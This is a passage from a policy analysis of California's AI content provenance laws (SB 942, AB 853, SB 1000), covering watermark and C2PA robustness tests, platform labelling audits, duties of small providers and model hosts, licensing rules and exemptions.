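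A good test of labels would use a scrolling feed with the usual mix of jokes, news, adverts and family pictures. Researchers would randomly assign people to see no labels, labels only on the few AI pictures whose makers might choose to add them, labels on all AI pictures, a platform notice in plain view, or the same notice behind a click. Some AI pictures should be missing their hidden marks, and a few real photographs should carry forged labels. The researchers would record what people noticed, believed and shared. A few days later, they would send participants the same pictures in a private message, without any platform notice, and ask where the pictures came from.

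The test would need roughly 2,750 people in each group, or almost 14,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.8-point improvement that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, if everyone judged one such post. A large platform could easily recruit that many by varying its notices when the duty begins. If people who saw the notice still knew the pictures' origins when they saw them again in a message, the legislature would have lost little by dropping the label. If they had forgotten, that would be a good argument for putting a label back on the content itself and making it compulsory this time.

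## Do hidden labels survive, and do platforms show them?

A platform can show a notice on an AI picture only if the generator marked the file, the mark was still there when somebody posted the picture, and the platform read the mark. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that good watermarks survive most accidental damage but not a determined attacker. They also suggest that many labels are missing because the platform never looked for the kind of mark the generator used.

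### Why optimists want two marks

Optimists accept that neither a signed manifest nor a watermark is enough alone. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that re-encoding, resizing, a screenshot or a platform's upload software strips or invalidates a signed C2PA manifest. A watermark can last long enough to lead back to the lost manifest, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). Young and colleagues, who work for C2PA co-founder Microsoft, consider this pairing the most promising defence against attacks, as long as a highly secure system signed the manifest.

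| What happens to the file | Signed manifest | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or format conversion | Lost or invalid, unless the software signs a new one | Good ones survive common formats |
| Screenshot | Lost | Should survive if the copy isn't tiny or heavily cropped |
| Heavy crop | Lost or invalid, unless the software signs a new one | Depends on the watermark |
| Photograph of a screen | Lost | May be lost |

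The standards are also improving. C2PA now has a public registry of products that conform to its specification. Since version 2.3, it also grades signing certificates by security level, so a platform can tell a record signed in a well-protected system from one signed on a device that its owner could have tampered with. C2PA also lists methods for reconnecting a stripped file with its record. In September 2026 the list had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, as Kazempourradi and colleagues report. (A fingerprint is a code computed from the content, which a service can look up in a database.)

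The length of that list is also a problem for California, because a platform trying to recover a lost manifest would need the right one of 44 decoders and access to the database that holds the record. AB 853 requires platforms to detect standard provenance data in the files they distribute. It isn't clear whether this covers a number hidden in the pixels that points to a record on another company's server. If it doesn't, platforms can ignore the watermark, and it will work as a backup only for people who use the provider's own checking tool.

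### What the durability clause demands

SB 1000 requires a hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Anyone can delete a signed manifest, and many people do so by accident. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a platform could deter deliberate deletion only by treating a missing manifest as suspicious. That would be unfair until nearly all genuine content has a manifest.

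The manifest is better at revealing tampering, because a change normally breaks the signature. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA's check ignores changes in an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that the entire file is unchanged.

Watermarks are harder to remove than metadata but may not have room for the information the Act requires. PixelSeal, an openly available image watermark, carries 256 bits, or about 32 letters, which is enough for an identifier or a short link. AudioSeal, a similar system for sound, carries 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. A busy music generator would soon use up those values and have to put its identifiers in metadata, where they are easily lost.

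A careful provider therefore needs both a manifest and a watermark. The Act doesn't say that every component must be equally durable, so a manifest with the details and a watermark that links back to it would probably comply. A manifest alone probably wouldn't, because adding a watermark to an image is clearly feasible. It is also cheap. PixelSeal's licence allows commercial use, and Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate its computing cost at $0.0026 per thousand megapixels, or about $2.60 for a million one-megapixel images, not counting storage or idle machines.

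The word "extraordinarily" is harder to interpret. If it means that even an expert can't remove the mark, no current watermark is likely to qualify, and providers would have to rely on the feasibility limit. Senator Becker wrote, in a statement that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June 2026, that some methods "aren't yet robust enough" to withstand attacks or certain changes, such as ordinary file compression. A more workable reading would compare a provider's mark with the best one available to others. A company whose watermark disappears after a moderate crop would then struggle to argue that a better one is infeasible if a free alternative survives.

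*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its own watermark, notes that a company can keep improving the software that reads a watermark but can't change the marks in pictures already in circulation. A mark that was very hard to remove in 2026 may be easy to remove in 2029, and the Act doesn't say which date counts.

### How watermarks performed in tests

Google reports the best results. Its researchers marked 10,000 photographic images at 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 common changes, such as compression, noise, colour shifts and crops. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked images on average, even under the most severe changes. The version of SynthID for use outside Google detected 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. Among openly available alternatives in the random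 test, WAM detected about 91%, Video Seal about 89% and TrustMark-Q about 79%.

These figures come from a company testing its own product. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that developers usually choose the rivals, images and settings for such comparisons themselves. Their benchmark confirms that cropping is a serious weakness of some rivals, but it can't confirm Google's number because it covers only openly available watermarks. They tested 85 images, and the table shows how much of each hidden message the decoder read correctly. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

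| Watermark | Bits correct after JPEG compression (quality 75) | Images with every bit correct after the same compression | Bits correct after a crop to half the width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, light setting | 98.8% | 31.8% | 82.6% |
| WAM | 99.4% or more | 91.8% or more | 96.4% |
| Video Seal | 99.7% or more | 65.9% or more | 50.3% |
| TrustMark-Q, slightly strengthened | 100% | 100% | 51.0% |

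(For TrustMark, the middle column counts messages that were right after error correction.)

The middle column matters because the Act requires a unique identifier, and one wrong bit can turn an identifier into a different one or an invalid one. A mark that only has to show which company's generator made the picture can tolerate many errors, because the company can put the same pattern in every picture and accept a close match. The benchmark counted PixelSeal's mark as detected if at least 167 of its 256 bits matched. If each bit matches by chance like a fair coin toss, an unmarked picture should match about 128 bits and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 167. After JPEG compression, every PixelSeal image passed this test, though fewer than a third had a perfect message. At the light setting, the mark therefore reliably identifies the generator but often not the individual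 picture.

Detectors can also raise false alarms. When the researchers gave TrustMark's own detector four tries at each of the 85 unmarked images, it found a mark in 5 to 13 of them, depending on the version. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers checked for a particular expected message. A provider that left this check out of its public tool could wrongly tell many photographers that AI had made their pictures. Even at Google's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tool would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million genuine photographs.

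The evidence for audio is good, but there is less of it. On 46 clips, the standard AudioSeal model kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression. It also survived conversion to telephone-like quality, but AudioSeal's streaming version did no better than guessing after that conversion. This difference would matter to an investigator with a recording of a fake robocall like the one New Hampshire voters received in 2024. For video, the benchmark had only six clips of 2.5 seconds each. At their default strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal each fell below the benchmark's 95% standard on one clip. Doubling the strength fixed this but noticeably reduced picture quality.

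Products on the market may do worse than research models. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of Meta's preview checker in July. The checker recognised all 40 original pictures from Meta's generator but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's website had said the tool could recognise cropped images. The company replied that heavy cropping may destroy the signal, but people often crop pictures this much. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) also saw the detector for Google's SynthID watermark miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

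Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be "a great leap from 0". That is right for pictures people share carelessly, but the tools wouldn't necessarily catch 90% of the pictures whose makers want to hide their origin.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

The sceptics have the stronger case on deliberate attacks. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that one class of attack removes invisible watermarks from an image's pixels. They also cite experiments in which attackers evaded detectors while changing the picture less visibly than ordinary compression does. The EBU reports that internet users have already made tools that they say remove SynthID.

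Free watermarks are the most vulnerable to removal. According to Google's paper, removal is particularly easy when outsiders have the watermarking model itself, and an open release gives them that model. A small company that adopts PixelSeal or WAM therefore gets good protection against careless handling but poor protection against an expert. Google's secret decoder is safer, but other companies can read its marks only if Google lets them.

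Forging a mark can do more harm than removing one, because it gives viewers false information instead of none. Young and colleagues call attacks that make genuine content look synthetic, or synthetic content look genuine, "reversal" attacks. In June 2026, the Assembly committee's staff repeated their 2024 warning that a generator can return a genuine photograph unchanged except for an AI mark.

Young and colleagues suggest that checkers show which parts of a picture were edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. If somebody used AI to alter one corner of a real flood photograph to discredit it, a viewer could then see that the water was real. Drafts of SB 942 required the mark to identify the altered parts, but legislators dropped the rule in August 2024. Restoring it would be one of the better ways to limit the damage from misleading marks.

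Google's researchers propose another defence, in which a company accepts a watermark as genuine only if the picture resembles one in its database of past output. This would catch a watermark that an outsider had copied onto an unrelated photograph, but not one added by passing a real photograph through the generator, because that picture would be in the database too. The database is also expensive, and wrong matches become more common as it grows.

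Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera can't produce high-confidence records without a secure enclave, a protected area in its hardware. AB 853 doesn't require cameras to have one.

### How many generators mark their output

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) is the largest survey of whether image generators add hidden watermarks. It examined 50 widely used generators well before California's provider duties began. The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, then searched the files, documentation and available code for evidence of hidden marks.

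| Type of system | Tested | With a hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| App that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, so 14 systems, or 28%, marked all of them. Twelve of the 19 used metadata, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used an invisible watermark, including Google's Gemini, which used both. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the researchers could have missed watermarks they had no decoder for, and the way they downloaded some pictures may have removed metadata.

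Systems from companies with their own models usually marked their output, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. The researchers found that the mark in a developer's own product was often missing from apps that others built on the same model. If that is still true, large companies could comply almost perfectly while people got unmarked pictures from dozens of smaller apps.

The audit covered only images. For video and audio, the closest evidence is a test Indicator published on 12 August 2026, ten days after the provider duties began. It included generators of both kinds but examined whether companies had working public checkers, so it doesn't show what share of generators mark their files. OpenAI's checker still couldn't read video when EBU reviewed it that summer, and journalists were checking screenshots from clips instead.

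### How many marked posts the platforms labelled

Indicator has also audited five platforms twice. Both audits predate the law's duties for providers, which start in August 2026, and for platforms, which start in January 2027. For the first, published in October 2025, Indicator's staff posted AI images and videos 516 times over three weeks, and the platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%). For the second, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The results are in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

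| Platform | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 55%, the best result | 67% |
| LinkedIn | Lower than Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | Lower than Pinterest | About 50% |
| TikTok | Labelled only videos from its own tool | About a third |
| Instagram | Lower than Pinterest | 14% (15 of 105) |

David Evan Harris, who helped write the California Act, told Indicator that the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a little harsh, since every platform except Instagram had improved in five months without being legally required to, but it fits Instagram well enough. Its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Meta's own generator didn't seem to be adding C2PA records to its pictures.

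The failures seem to come from mismatched formats, which is more encouraging than the rates suggest. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, compares the formats. OpenAI and Google put their AI notices in C2PA manifests, but used different versions of the standard. Meta used a tag in IPTC's own photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA and recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read Meta's tag and OpenAI's manifests but couldn't interpret Google's more complex ones. LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Instagram seems to have read IPTC tags but not C2PA.

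So LinkedIn and Pinterest lost a third of the marks because they failed on one company's format, while apparently doing well on the other two. That is much easier to fix than a watermark that breaks under compression, and it doesn't require any new invention.

### Which failures the Act can cure

The Act is well suited to the problem on LinkedIn and Pinterest. SB 1000 pushes generators to use formats that other companies can read, and AB 853 will require platforms to look for those formats. If both rules had applied in March 2026, Pinterest could not legally have ignored Google's manifests just because they were complicated.

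Platforms may have to detect Meta's IPTC tag, because IPTC is an established standards body and its metadata is widely used. But the tag is ordinary metadata that anyone can edit, so a platform could say that it doesn't "reliably indicate" an AI origin and refuse to show a notice. The tag also fails the durability clause by itself. IPTC recommends that generators use both its tag and a C2PA manifest, which is the safer choice under the Act.

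The Act can also reduce accidental loss of labels, though less directly. If a company's watermark doesn't survive routine cropping, the durability clause gives a city attorney grounds to ask why the company didn't use a stronger one. The provider duties should increase the share of generators that add marks, at least among companies California can reach.

The Act can do little about people who remove a mark before they post. The 2025 amendments dropped the ban on removal tools, and platforms don't have to label a file that has no provenance data. The Act also can't do much about someone who runs an open model at home with the marking code deleted, or about an anonymous foreign app whose owner ignores a $5,000 penalty. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues more generally that C2PA works best when the people involved aren't trying to defeat it. The Act will therefore probably label honest AI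 pictures fairly well but do badly with malicious ones, which its supporters talked about most.

### What an audit after January 2027 would have to measure

Indicator divided the number of labelled posts by the number of AI posts. This is the right measure of what viewers see, but it doesn't show who broke the law. Suppose an auditor makes 100 pictures. The generators mark 90 of them, 80 still have a readable standard mark when the auditor uploads them, and the platform shows a notice on 60. Viewers saw a label on 60% of the pictures, but the platform labelled 75% of the 80 it had a duty to label. The generators failed to mark ten pictures, and another ten had marks that didn't last until upload. An auditor can tell these failures apart only by checking every file before uploading it.

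The auditor would also need to include many generators. In March, testing a hundred more Google pictures would have shown almost nothing new about Pinterest, because Pinterest missed all of them for the same reason. Thirty files from each of 20 generators, including small ones, would be much more useful than 200 files from each of three. Kazempourradi and colleagues handle a similar problem in their statistics by counting an original and all its altered copies as one case. Indicator found that results also depended on the device used for uploading, so the auditor should post from phones as well as computers.

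The test files should include AI pictures, some unaltered and others cropped, converted or copied by screenshot. The auditor should add genuine photographs with signed camera records, since the platforms must give notice of those too. Photographs without any mark would test for false alarms, and a few genuine photographs with misleading AI marks would test whether the notice helps viewers see that something is wrong. The sample should also include search engines and large messaging services, which Indicator's two audits did not cover.

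For each post, the auditor should record whether the notice gives all the details the law requires, count the clicks needed to reach it, and try to open the full record. The auditor should also download the file, or follow the platform's link, to see whether the data is still there. A labelling rate can't replace this check, which distinguishes platforms that kept the record but failed to display it from those that deleted it.

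The Act doesn't assign such an audit to any state agency, so journalists and researchers will probably have to do it. Their results could help in court, because a company that has received a report showing that its upload software deletes C2PA manifests can hardly claim that it removed later ones unknowingly.

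## Who must comply: small providers, licensees and exempt products

Companies that develop their own image generators usually mark the output, but many apps and models that other people build on them don't. For two years the Act could do little about these apps and models, because it covered only systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. In September 2026, SB 1000 removed that threshold, rewrote the rules for businesses that license someone else's generator, and changed the list of exempt products.

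| Who or what | SB 942 (2024) | AB 853 (2025) | SB 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of GenAI systems | Over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | No change | Any size |
| Websites that offer models for download | No duty | Any size, from 2027 | Same wording, but it affects many more models |
| Licensees | Must stop if the provider revokes the licence | No change | Must fix the system or stop after a warning |
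| Games, television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" that users don't generate | Exempt | Exempt | Only video games exempt |
| Assistive technology | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt until 2029 |

### Why SB 1000 removed the threshold

In a statement that CalMatters reproduces, Senator Becker defended the change by arguing that following current provenance standards is cheap compared with developing a model. Senate staff said another aim was to make people who download and modify open-source systems include the hidden marks too.

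These reasons don't fit together well. Becker's comparison works for a company that spends millions on training a model. Somebody who downloads a finished model avoids nearly all of that cost and may spend only a weekend changing it, so working out what the Act requires could take them longer than building the product.

But marking costs little in absolute terms, since a free watermark adds only a few dollars of computing per million pictures. The staff's reason is also strong by itself. Under SB 942, somebody could take a company's open model, delete the marking code and publish the result. Unless the licence required marking, that person had no duty to mark anything until the new version passed 1,000,000 monthly users. A user count also works better for websites than for downloaded models, which people run on their own computers, where the developer can't count them.

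A small system can also do serious harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), people have used open models to build "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes. Such an app with only a few hundred users can do great damage in one school. A hidden mark wouldn't prevent that, but without the threshold a city attorney could make a case against the app's owner just by showing that the pictures lack the mark.

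*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post from August 2026, argues on behalf of small developers. It estimates that the old threshold covered "maybe a dozen companies", all with compliance departments. After the change, a developer who uploads a single modified model must meet every duty in the Act without a lawyer to interpret it.

### What one small developer has to do

Suppose a developer in Fresno downloads an *open-weight* image model, one whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can copy. She trains it further on photographs of rivers to improve its images of floods, then publishes her version for free. A few hundred people download it each month.

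Until 30 September 2026, she was too small to be a covered provider. Now she probably is one, because she has produced a GenAI system that the public in California can access. Some doubt remains because the Act doesn't say how much someone must change a model to produce a new one. Many developers also publish only a small file of changes that works with the original model, and that file may not be a GenAI system. But the Senate staff's explanation suggests that modified models count.

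If she is a covered provider, she has three main duties:

1. Pictures from her model must have a hidden mark with all the details that the Act requires, including her name.
2. She must offer a free verification tool or direct users to somebody else's.
3. When she licenses the model to people, she must notify them of their obligations under the Act.

The marking duty may reduce a hobbyist's privacy. A company loses little by putting its name in every picture, but hobbyists often publish models under a pseudonym, and the Act doesn't specify whether a pseudonym satisfies the duty.

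Signing the mark is also harder for the Fresno developer than for a company that runs its generator online. Signing a C2PA manifest requires a private key, which the company can keep on its own server. If she included her key in the download, anyone could use it to sign pictures in her name. Each person who runs the model would need a separate key, or she would have to rely on unsigned metadata and a watermark.

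Being allowed to use somebody else's verification tool helps her a great deal. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* calls this option the most important part of the bill for small providers. But the tool must be clearly accessible "through the user interface" of her system, and a file of weights has no user interface. A link on the download page might satisfy a court, but people who get the model from a friend wouldn't see it.

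The hardest requirement to meet is that the mark be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The blog post points out that anyone with the weights can delete the marking step in an afternoon, or retrain the model until a built-in watermark disappears. It concludes that the Act either excuses open models completely through its feasibility limit or makes them illegal to publish.

The Act could also be read more moderately. It requires the mark "to the extent" that it is technically feasible, which suggests that a developer must do as much as she can. She can't stop anyone from deleting the code that marks pictures, but she can include it by default and choose a watermark that survives cropping. Anyone who deleted the code and published the modified version would also be a covered provider, and would be breaking the Act. But removing the threshold does not affect someone who deletes the code at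 home and posts only the pictures, because that person is not a covered provider.

If the Fresno developer ignores the Act, she faces the same $5,000 daily penalty as Google, because the Act sets no lower amount for small or non-commercial providers. Large companies had almost two years to prepare between the signing of SB 942 and the start of their duties, but the urgency clause applied the Act to small providers on the day Governor Newsom signed SB 1000. Small providers could have tracked the bill from February, though few hobbyists follow legislation.

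The new definition also covers systems that can't deceive anyone. For example, machine learning students often train a small model to draw handwritten digits, and if a student publishes one, the Act requires hidden marks on its images. The definition of a covered provider also includes makers of systems that generate only text, as TechInformed noted before the change. They have nothing to mark, but read literally, the Act still requires a small chatbot company to offer a tool for checking whether its system made a picture.

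AB 3211, which failed in 2024, had a better test for which systems to cover, because it included only those that could produce realistic fakes. The legislature could have used that test in SB 1000 and given small providers six months to comply.

### Websites that host models

AB 853 also gave a duty to the websites that distribute such models. From 1 January 2027, a GenAI hosting platform must not "knowingly make available" a GenAI system that doesn't place the disclosures described in the Act's section on hidden marks. Hugging Face and GitHub are examples, but the duty applies to platforms of any size, including a university's copy of a model collection and the Fresno developer's own website if she offers the model there.

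Assemblymember Wicks's May 2025 draft was much stricter. In the versions that CalMatters reproduces, it covered any website that made a GenAI system available for use, even if the owner didn't know that the marks were missing. Her amendments of 5 September 2025 limited the duty to downloads and added "knowingly". They also deleted "available for use" but kept "by a resident of the state", which left the definition ungrammatical, a mistake that SB 1000 repeated.

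These amendments narrowed a duty on hosts that had been in the bill since May, but TechNet and CCIA complained that they imposed new obligations. Their stronger objection was that the bill didn't settle who is liable after somebody modifies content downstream.

The Act doesn't define "knowingly", which ordinarily means being aware of the facts. A host would probably break the rule if it kept offering a model after researchers sent it test pictures proving that the model adds no marks. Just failing to test every upload probably wouldn't break the rule. The marking step is often in separate software, so to test a model the host would have to run it and examine the pictures.

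This gives hosts a reason not to test models, since they, unlike large social networks, have no duty to check. A host would have to remove any unmarked models it found, but could keep offering them if it never tested.

SB 1000 greatly increased the number of models that the hosting rule affects, without changing the rule's wording. The rule refers to disclosures that only covered providers have to make. With the threshold in place, it would have applied only to models from a few large companies, and in January 2027 a host could have offered the Fresno developer's model without any marks. Now, if the host knows that the marks are missing, it must remove the model or block Californians from downloading it.

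The rule could also mean that AB 853 already banned every system that doesn't place these disclosures, whoever made it. Text models never place them, so they would be banned too, and nobody suggested that Wicks intended this.

The effect could be large, because most of the Hugging Face models and apps in the 2025 survey of image generators had no hidden mark. AB 853 exempts camera models first produced before 2028 but has no similar exception for old image models. A host may therefore have to withdraw a model from 2022 whose developer stopped maintaining it years ago.

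*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* predicts that hosts' lawyers will respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian users or a rule that uploaders must declare their models compliant. It considers all three bad, but a declaration seems fairly harmless and would tell many small developers about a law they had never heard of. Blocking Californians would be worse. It would comply with the Act without protecting them, because people elsewhere could still use the model to make pictures that Californians see.

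Hosts can face smaller penalties than developers. The $5,000 penalty applies to any "violator", which includes hosts, but the rule that counts each day as a separate violation names only covered providers, large online platforms and capture device manufacturers. A host that knowingly offered one unmarked model for 30 days might therefore owe $5,000, while the model's developer might owe $150,000. If each model counted as a separate violation, a host offering 1,000 unmarked models would owe $5 million.

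### Licensing: from revocation to a warning

Many businesses license a generator and put it in a photo editor or an advertising tool, where they may be able to switch off the marking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) required the provider to forbid this by contract and to revoke the licence of anyone who did it, but SB 1000 replaced revocation with a choice.

| Step | SB 942 | SB 1000, June draft | SB 1000, as enacted |
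|---|---|---|---|
| Provider grants a licence | Contract requires the licensee to keep the system able to add hidden marks | Licence requires compliance with the Act and lets the provider end it | Provider notifies the licensee of its obligations |
| Provider learns that a licensee's changes break the rules | Revokes the licence within 96 hours | Ends an identifiable licensee's authorization within 72 hours | Ends an identifiable licensee's authorization or sends a warning within 72 hours |
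| Licensee responds | Stops using the system after revocation | Stops using or offering the system, including copies | After a warning, fixes the system or stops, and reports to the provider within 96 hours |
| Licensee doesn't comply | Public lawyers can sue | Public lawyers can sue | Provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General |

Suppose an update to a photo app accidentally breaks the marking, and the generator's provider finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday. SB 942 required the provider to revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday and gave the app's owner no right to fix the fault first. SB 1000 gives the provider until 9 a.m. on Thursday to end the licence or send a warning. If the provider sends a warning right at the deadline, the owner has until 9 a.m. the next Monday to restore the marks or stop using the generator, and to report which it did. Unmarked pictures could therefore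 appear for a week instead of four days, but the owner could keep the generator by fixing the fault in time.

If the owner sends no report, or admits to doing neither, the provider must notify the Attorney General, whose office must set up a way to receive these notices. The Act sets no deadline for the provider to notify the Attorney General.

Becker's first draft in February 2026 was stricter than SB 942 and gave the provider only 48 hours to revoke the licence. The June amendments extended this to 72 hours, limited the duty to identifiable licensees and stated that providers don't have to monitor anyone. The warning came in August, and an Assembly floor analysis described it as a "notice-and-cure" provision that accounts for common licensing practices.

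The revocation rule was especially awkward for open-source software. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* explains that common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, and reports that a coalition including GitHub publicly objected to the rule. Bradley Kuhn, a free-software advocate, replied that GitHub had the mechanics wrong and that the disputed systems weren't free software.

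The August amendments, which came after the blog post, removed most of this conflict. A developer can now keep an irrevocable licence, add a notice about the Act, and send a warning if an identifiable licensee removes the marks. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop, and a copyright owner's permission doesn't excuse anyone from obeying state law. But copies others have already made will stay in circulation.

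The final text has two gaps. SB 942 required licensees to stop using a system once they had lost the licence, but SB 1000 requires them to fix the system or stop using it only after a warning. A provider that ends the licence without sending a warning may have to rely on contract or copyright law to make the licensee stop. The procedure also begins only when a licensee has modified the GenAI system, so it may not cover an app that strips the metadata from finished pictures, perhaps by compressing them, without changing the system itself.

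### What TechNet asked for

TechNet supported the June draft but wanted changes for companies that sell to other businesses. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet asked for a clear exemption for business uses. It argued that without one, providers could be liable for content that customers generate without the provider's knowledge or control.

Becker didn't add the exemption, and this argument for it is weak. The Act penalises a provider for failing to mark a picture, whatever the picture shows, and software can add the mark without anyone looking at the content. The exemption would also have excluded many images the public sees, including advertisements.

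TechNet's request makes more sense for pictures that never leave a company, such as a carmaker's design sketches. The Act covers only "publicly accessible" systems, so it doesn't cover a generator that the carmaker built for its own staff. But the Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", and the phrase might include a tool that any business can buy. A definition would have helped these companies without exempting advertisements.

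TechNet also complained that the bill made developers police their licensees, and asked that licensees be directly responsible. It got roughly half of what it wanted. The June draft already ruled out a duty to monitor licensees, and the August amendments let providers warn a licensee instead of revoking its license. Licensees now have a direct duty to respond to a warning. But a provider that learns of a problem must still act within 72 hours and may have to report the licensee to the Attorney General.

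### What a licensee risks

Under SB 942, only a covered provider could owe the $5,000 penalty. If a licensee kept using a generator after losing its licence, government lawyers could only ask a court to order it to stop and to pay their legal fees.

AB 853 made this less clear. It extended the penalty from covered providers to any "violator" but kept the separate clause on licensees. A court could have read the two together and imposed the penalty on a licensee, or treated the separate clause as the only remedy.

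SB 1000's June draft then moved the licensing rules without updating that clause, which would have left it referring to a paragraph that no longer existed. The August amendments deleted the clause. A licensee that ignores a warning now owes $5,000 plus legal fees, like any other violator. Government lawyers lost their express right to seek a court order against such a licensee, though they could probably still seek one under California's general unfair competition law.

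A single $5,000 penalty is small for most businesses, and the daily counting rule doesn't mention licensees, but many licensees face a larger risk of being treated as providers themselves. A company that modifies a licensed generator and offers the result to the public has probably produced its own GenAI system. Since SB 1000 the Act has had no size threshold, so that company is a covered provider and could owe $5,000 for every day without marks. The Act doesn't protect a licensee from this penalty even if it fixes the problem within 96 hours. This undermines the purpose of the warning, and one more sentence in the bill would have fixed it.

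### Synthetic voices and disability

Some people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, use an AI voice when they can no longer speak. In a letter of 9 June 2026, Disability Rights California warned that labels could misrepresent "human-authored speech as synthetic content," since the user chooses the words even if software produces the sound. It also warned that labels could reveal the speaker's disability.

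Becker's February draft exempted products mainly intended for accessibility, but only if they were designed to prevent people, where feasible, from downloading or storing the output. That condition would not have suited people who wanted to use such a product to send a voice message. The March amendments removed the exemption.

In June, Disability Rights California asked legislators to exempt assistive audio technology. Becker worried that dishonest companies would use an exemption to avoid the Act, so his amendments instead required the hidden mark to indicate whether a system is primarily assistive. This addressed part of the complaint, because anyone who checked a recording could learn that the synthetic voice probably belonged to a disabled person, not a scammer. But the mark would also disclose the person's disability, which the group had warned about.

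Committee staff then suggested delaying the new item in the mark. The August amendments went further and exempted assistive systems from the whole Act until 1 January 2029. This exemption is broader than the one Disability Rights California had requested, because it covers images and video as well as audio. But it applies only to systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", so if a person with ALS uses a general voice-cloning service, the audio still carries the ordinary AI mark.

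The delay only postpones the privacy problem. If a man with ALS sends a recorded message through an assistive app in December 2028, the file needs no mark, but a month later the same message will need one showing that AI made it and that the system is assistive. The legislature could let him choose whether to include the assistive label, just as the Act lets people choose whether a verification tool shows their names.

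To discourage abuse of the exemption, SB 1000 sets a penalty of $50,000 per violation for a covered provider that falsely represents its system as primarily assistive. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a false claim lasting 30 days could cost $1.5 million, ten times the penalty for leaving out the marks over the same period. The Act doesn't specify whether an honest mistake counts. The penalty doesn't apply to a scammer who uses a genuine assistive app to imitate somebody's voice.

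The special penalty expires on 1 January 2029, but the ban on false claims remains. The ordinary $5,000 penalty excludes these claims, so from that day a company could break the ban without owing either penalty. If the company put the false claim in the hidden mark, a city attorney could still argue that the mark was defective and seek the $5,000 penalty.

### How the media exemption shrank to video games

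SB 942 exempted products that provide only "non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". Assembly staff later explained that the exemption responded to concerns from the video game industry. The wording covered much more than games, and nobody defined "interactive experiences".

From the start, Becker tried to use SB 1000 to narrow the exemption. His February draft limited it to video game systems that couldn't produce highly realistic images or videos. In March, he added a test of whether a reasonable person could confuse those images or videos with reality. The June amendments dropped the change after negotiations with the industry and the Assembly committee, and the committee reported in its 16 June analysis that the bill no longer affected the exemption.

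The Assembly made the change in a floor amendment on 21 August. The new text exempts only products that provide "exclusively non-user-generated videogames", as Morrison Foerster also notes. It removed television, streaming, films and interactive experiences from the exemption but didn't restore the test of realism. A game is therefore still exempt if its own software generates lifelike scenes, but not if it lets players generate pictures.

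No official analysis of the August version explains the change. CITED may have had some influence, because it had praised an earlier draft for removing vague terms such as "interactive experiences". That praise was out of date by the June hearing, but the August amendments made it accurate again. CITED's influence would explain the removal of the vague phrase better than the removal of films and television.

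The change appeared four days before the Assembly passed the bill. Its practical effect is probably modest. A streaming service that shows an AI-generated film doesn't become a covered provider, because it doesn't give the public access to the generator. The change matters more if the service's own software generates something for each viewer. For example, a service that uses AI to dub a film into the language each viewer picks could have relied on the old exemption, but may now have to put hidden marks in the audio.

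## How European, state and federal rules affected the Act

An image generator available in California is usually available in Paris and Seattle too, so its maker has to follow several governments' rules. Some people therefore want California to match the others, so that a company can build one marking system and platforms everywhere can read the marks. The Consumer Technology Association used a version of this argument against AB 853, which it thought set requirements before the technical standards were ready. It told legislators that standards need "time, industry convergence, and implementation capacity" (letter quoted in Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

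The arguments against waiting are that people go unprotected in the meantime and that a state copying its neighbours' laws may copy the weakest ones. Senator Josh Becker has drawn on both sides of the debate. In his August 2026 press release on the start of the Act, he described working with European officials on compatible rules, but he also presented California as acting "in the absence of federal leadership".

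### Why the provider duties began on 2 August

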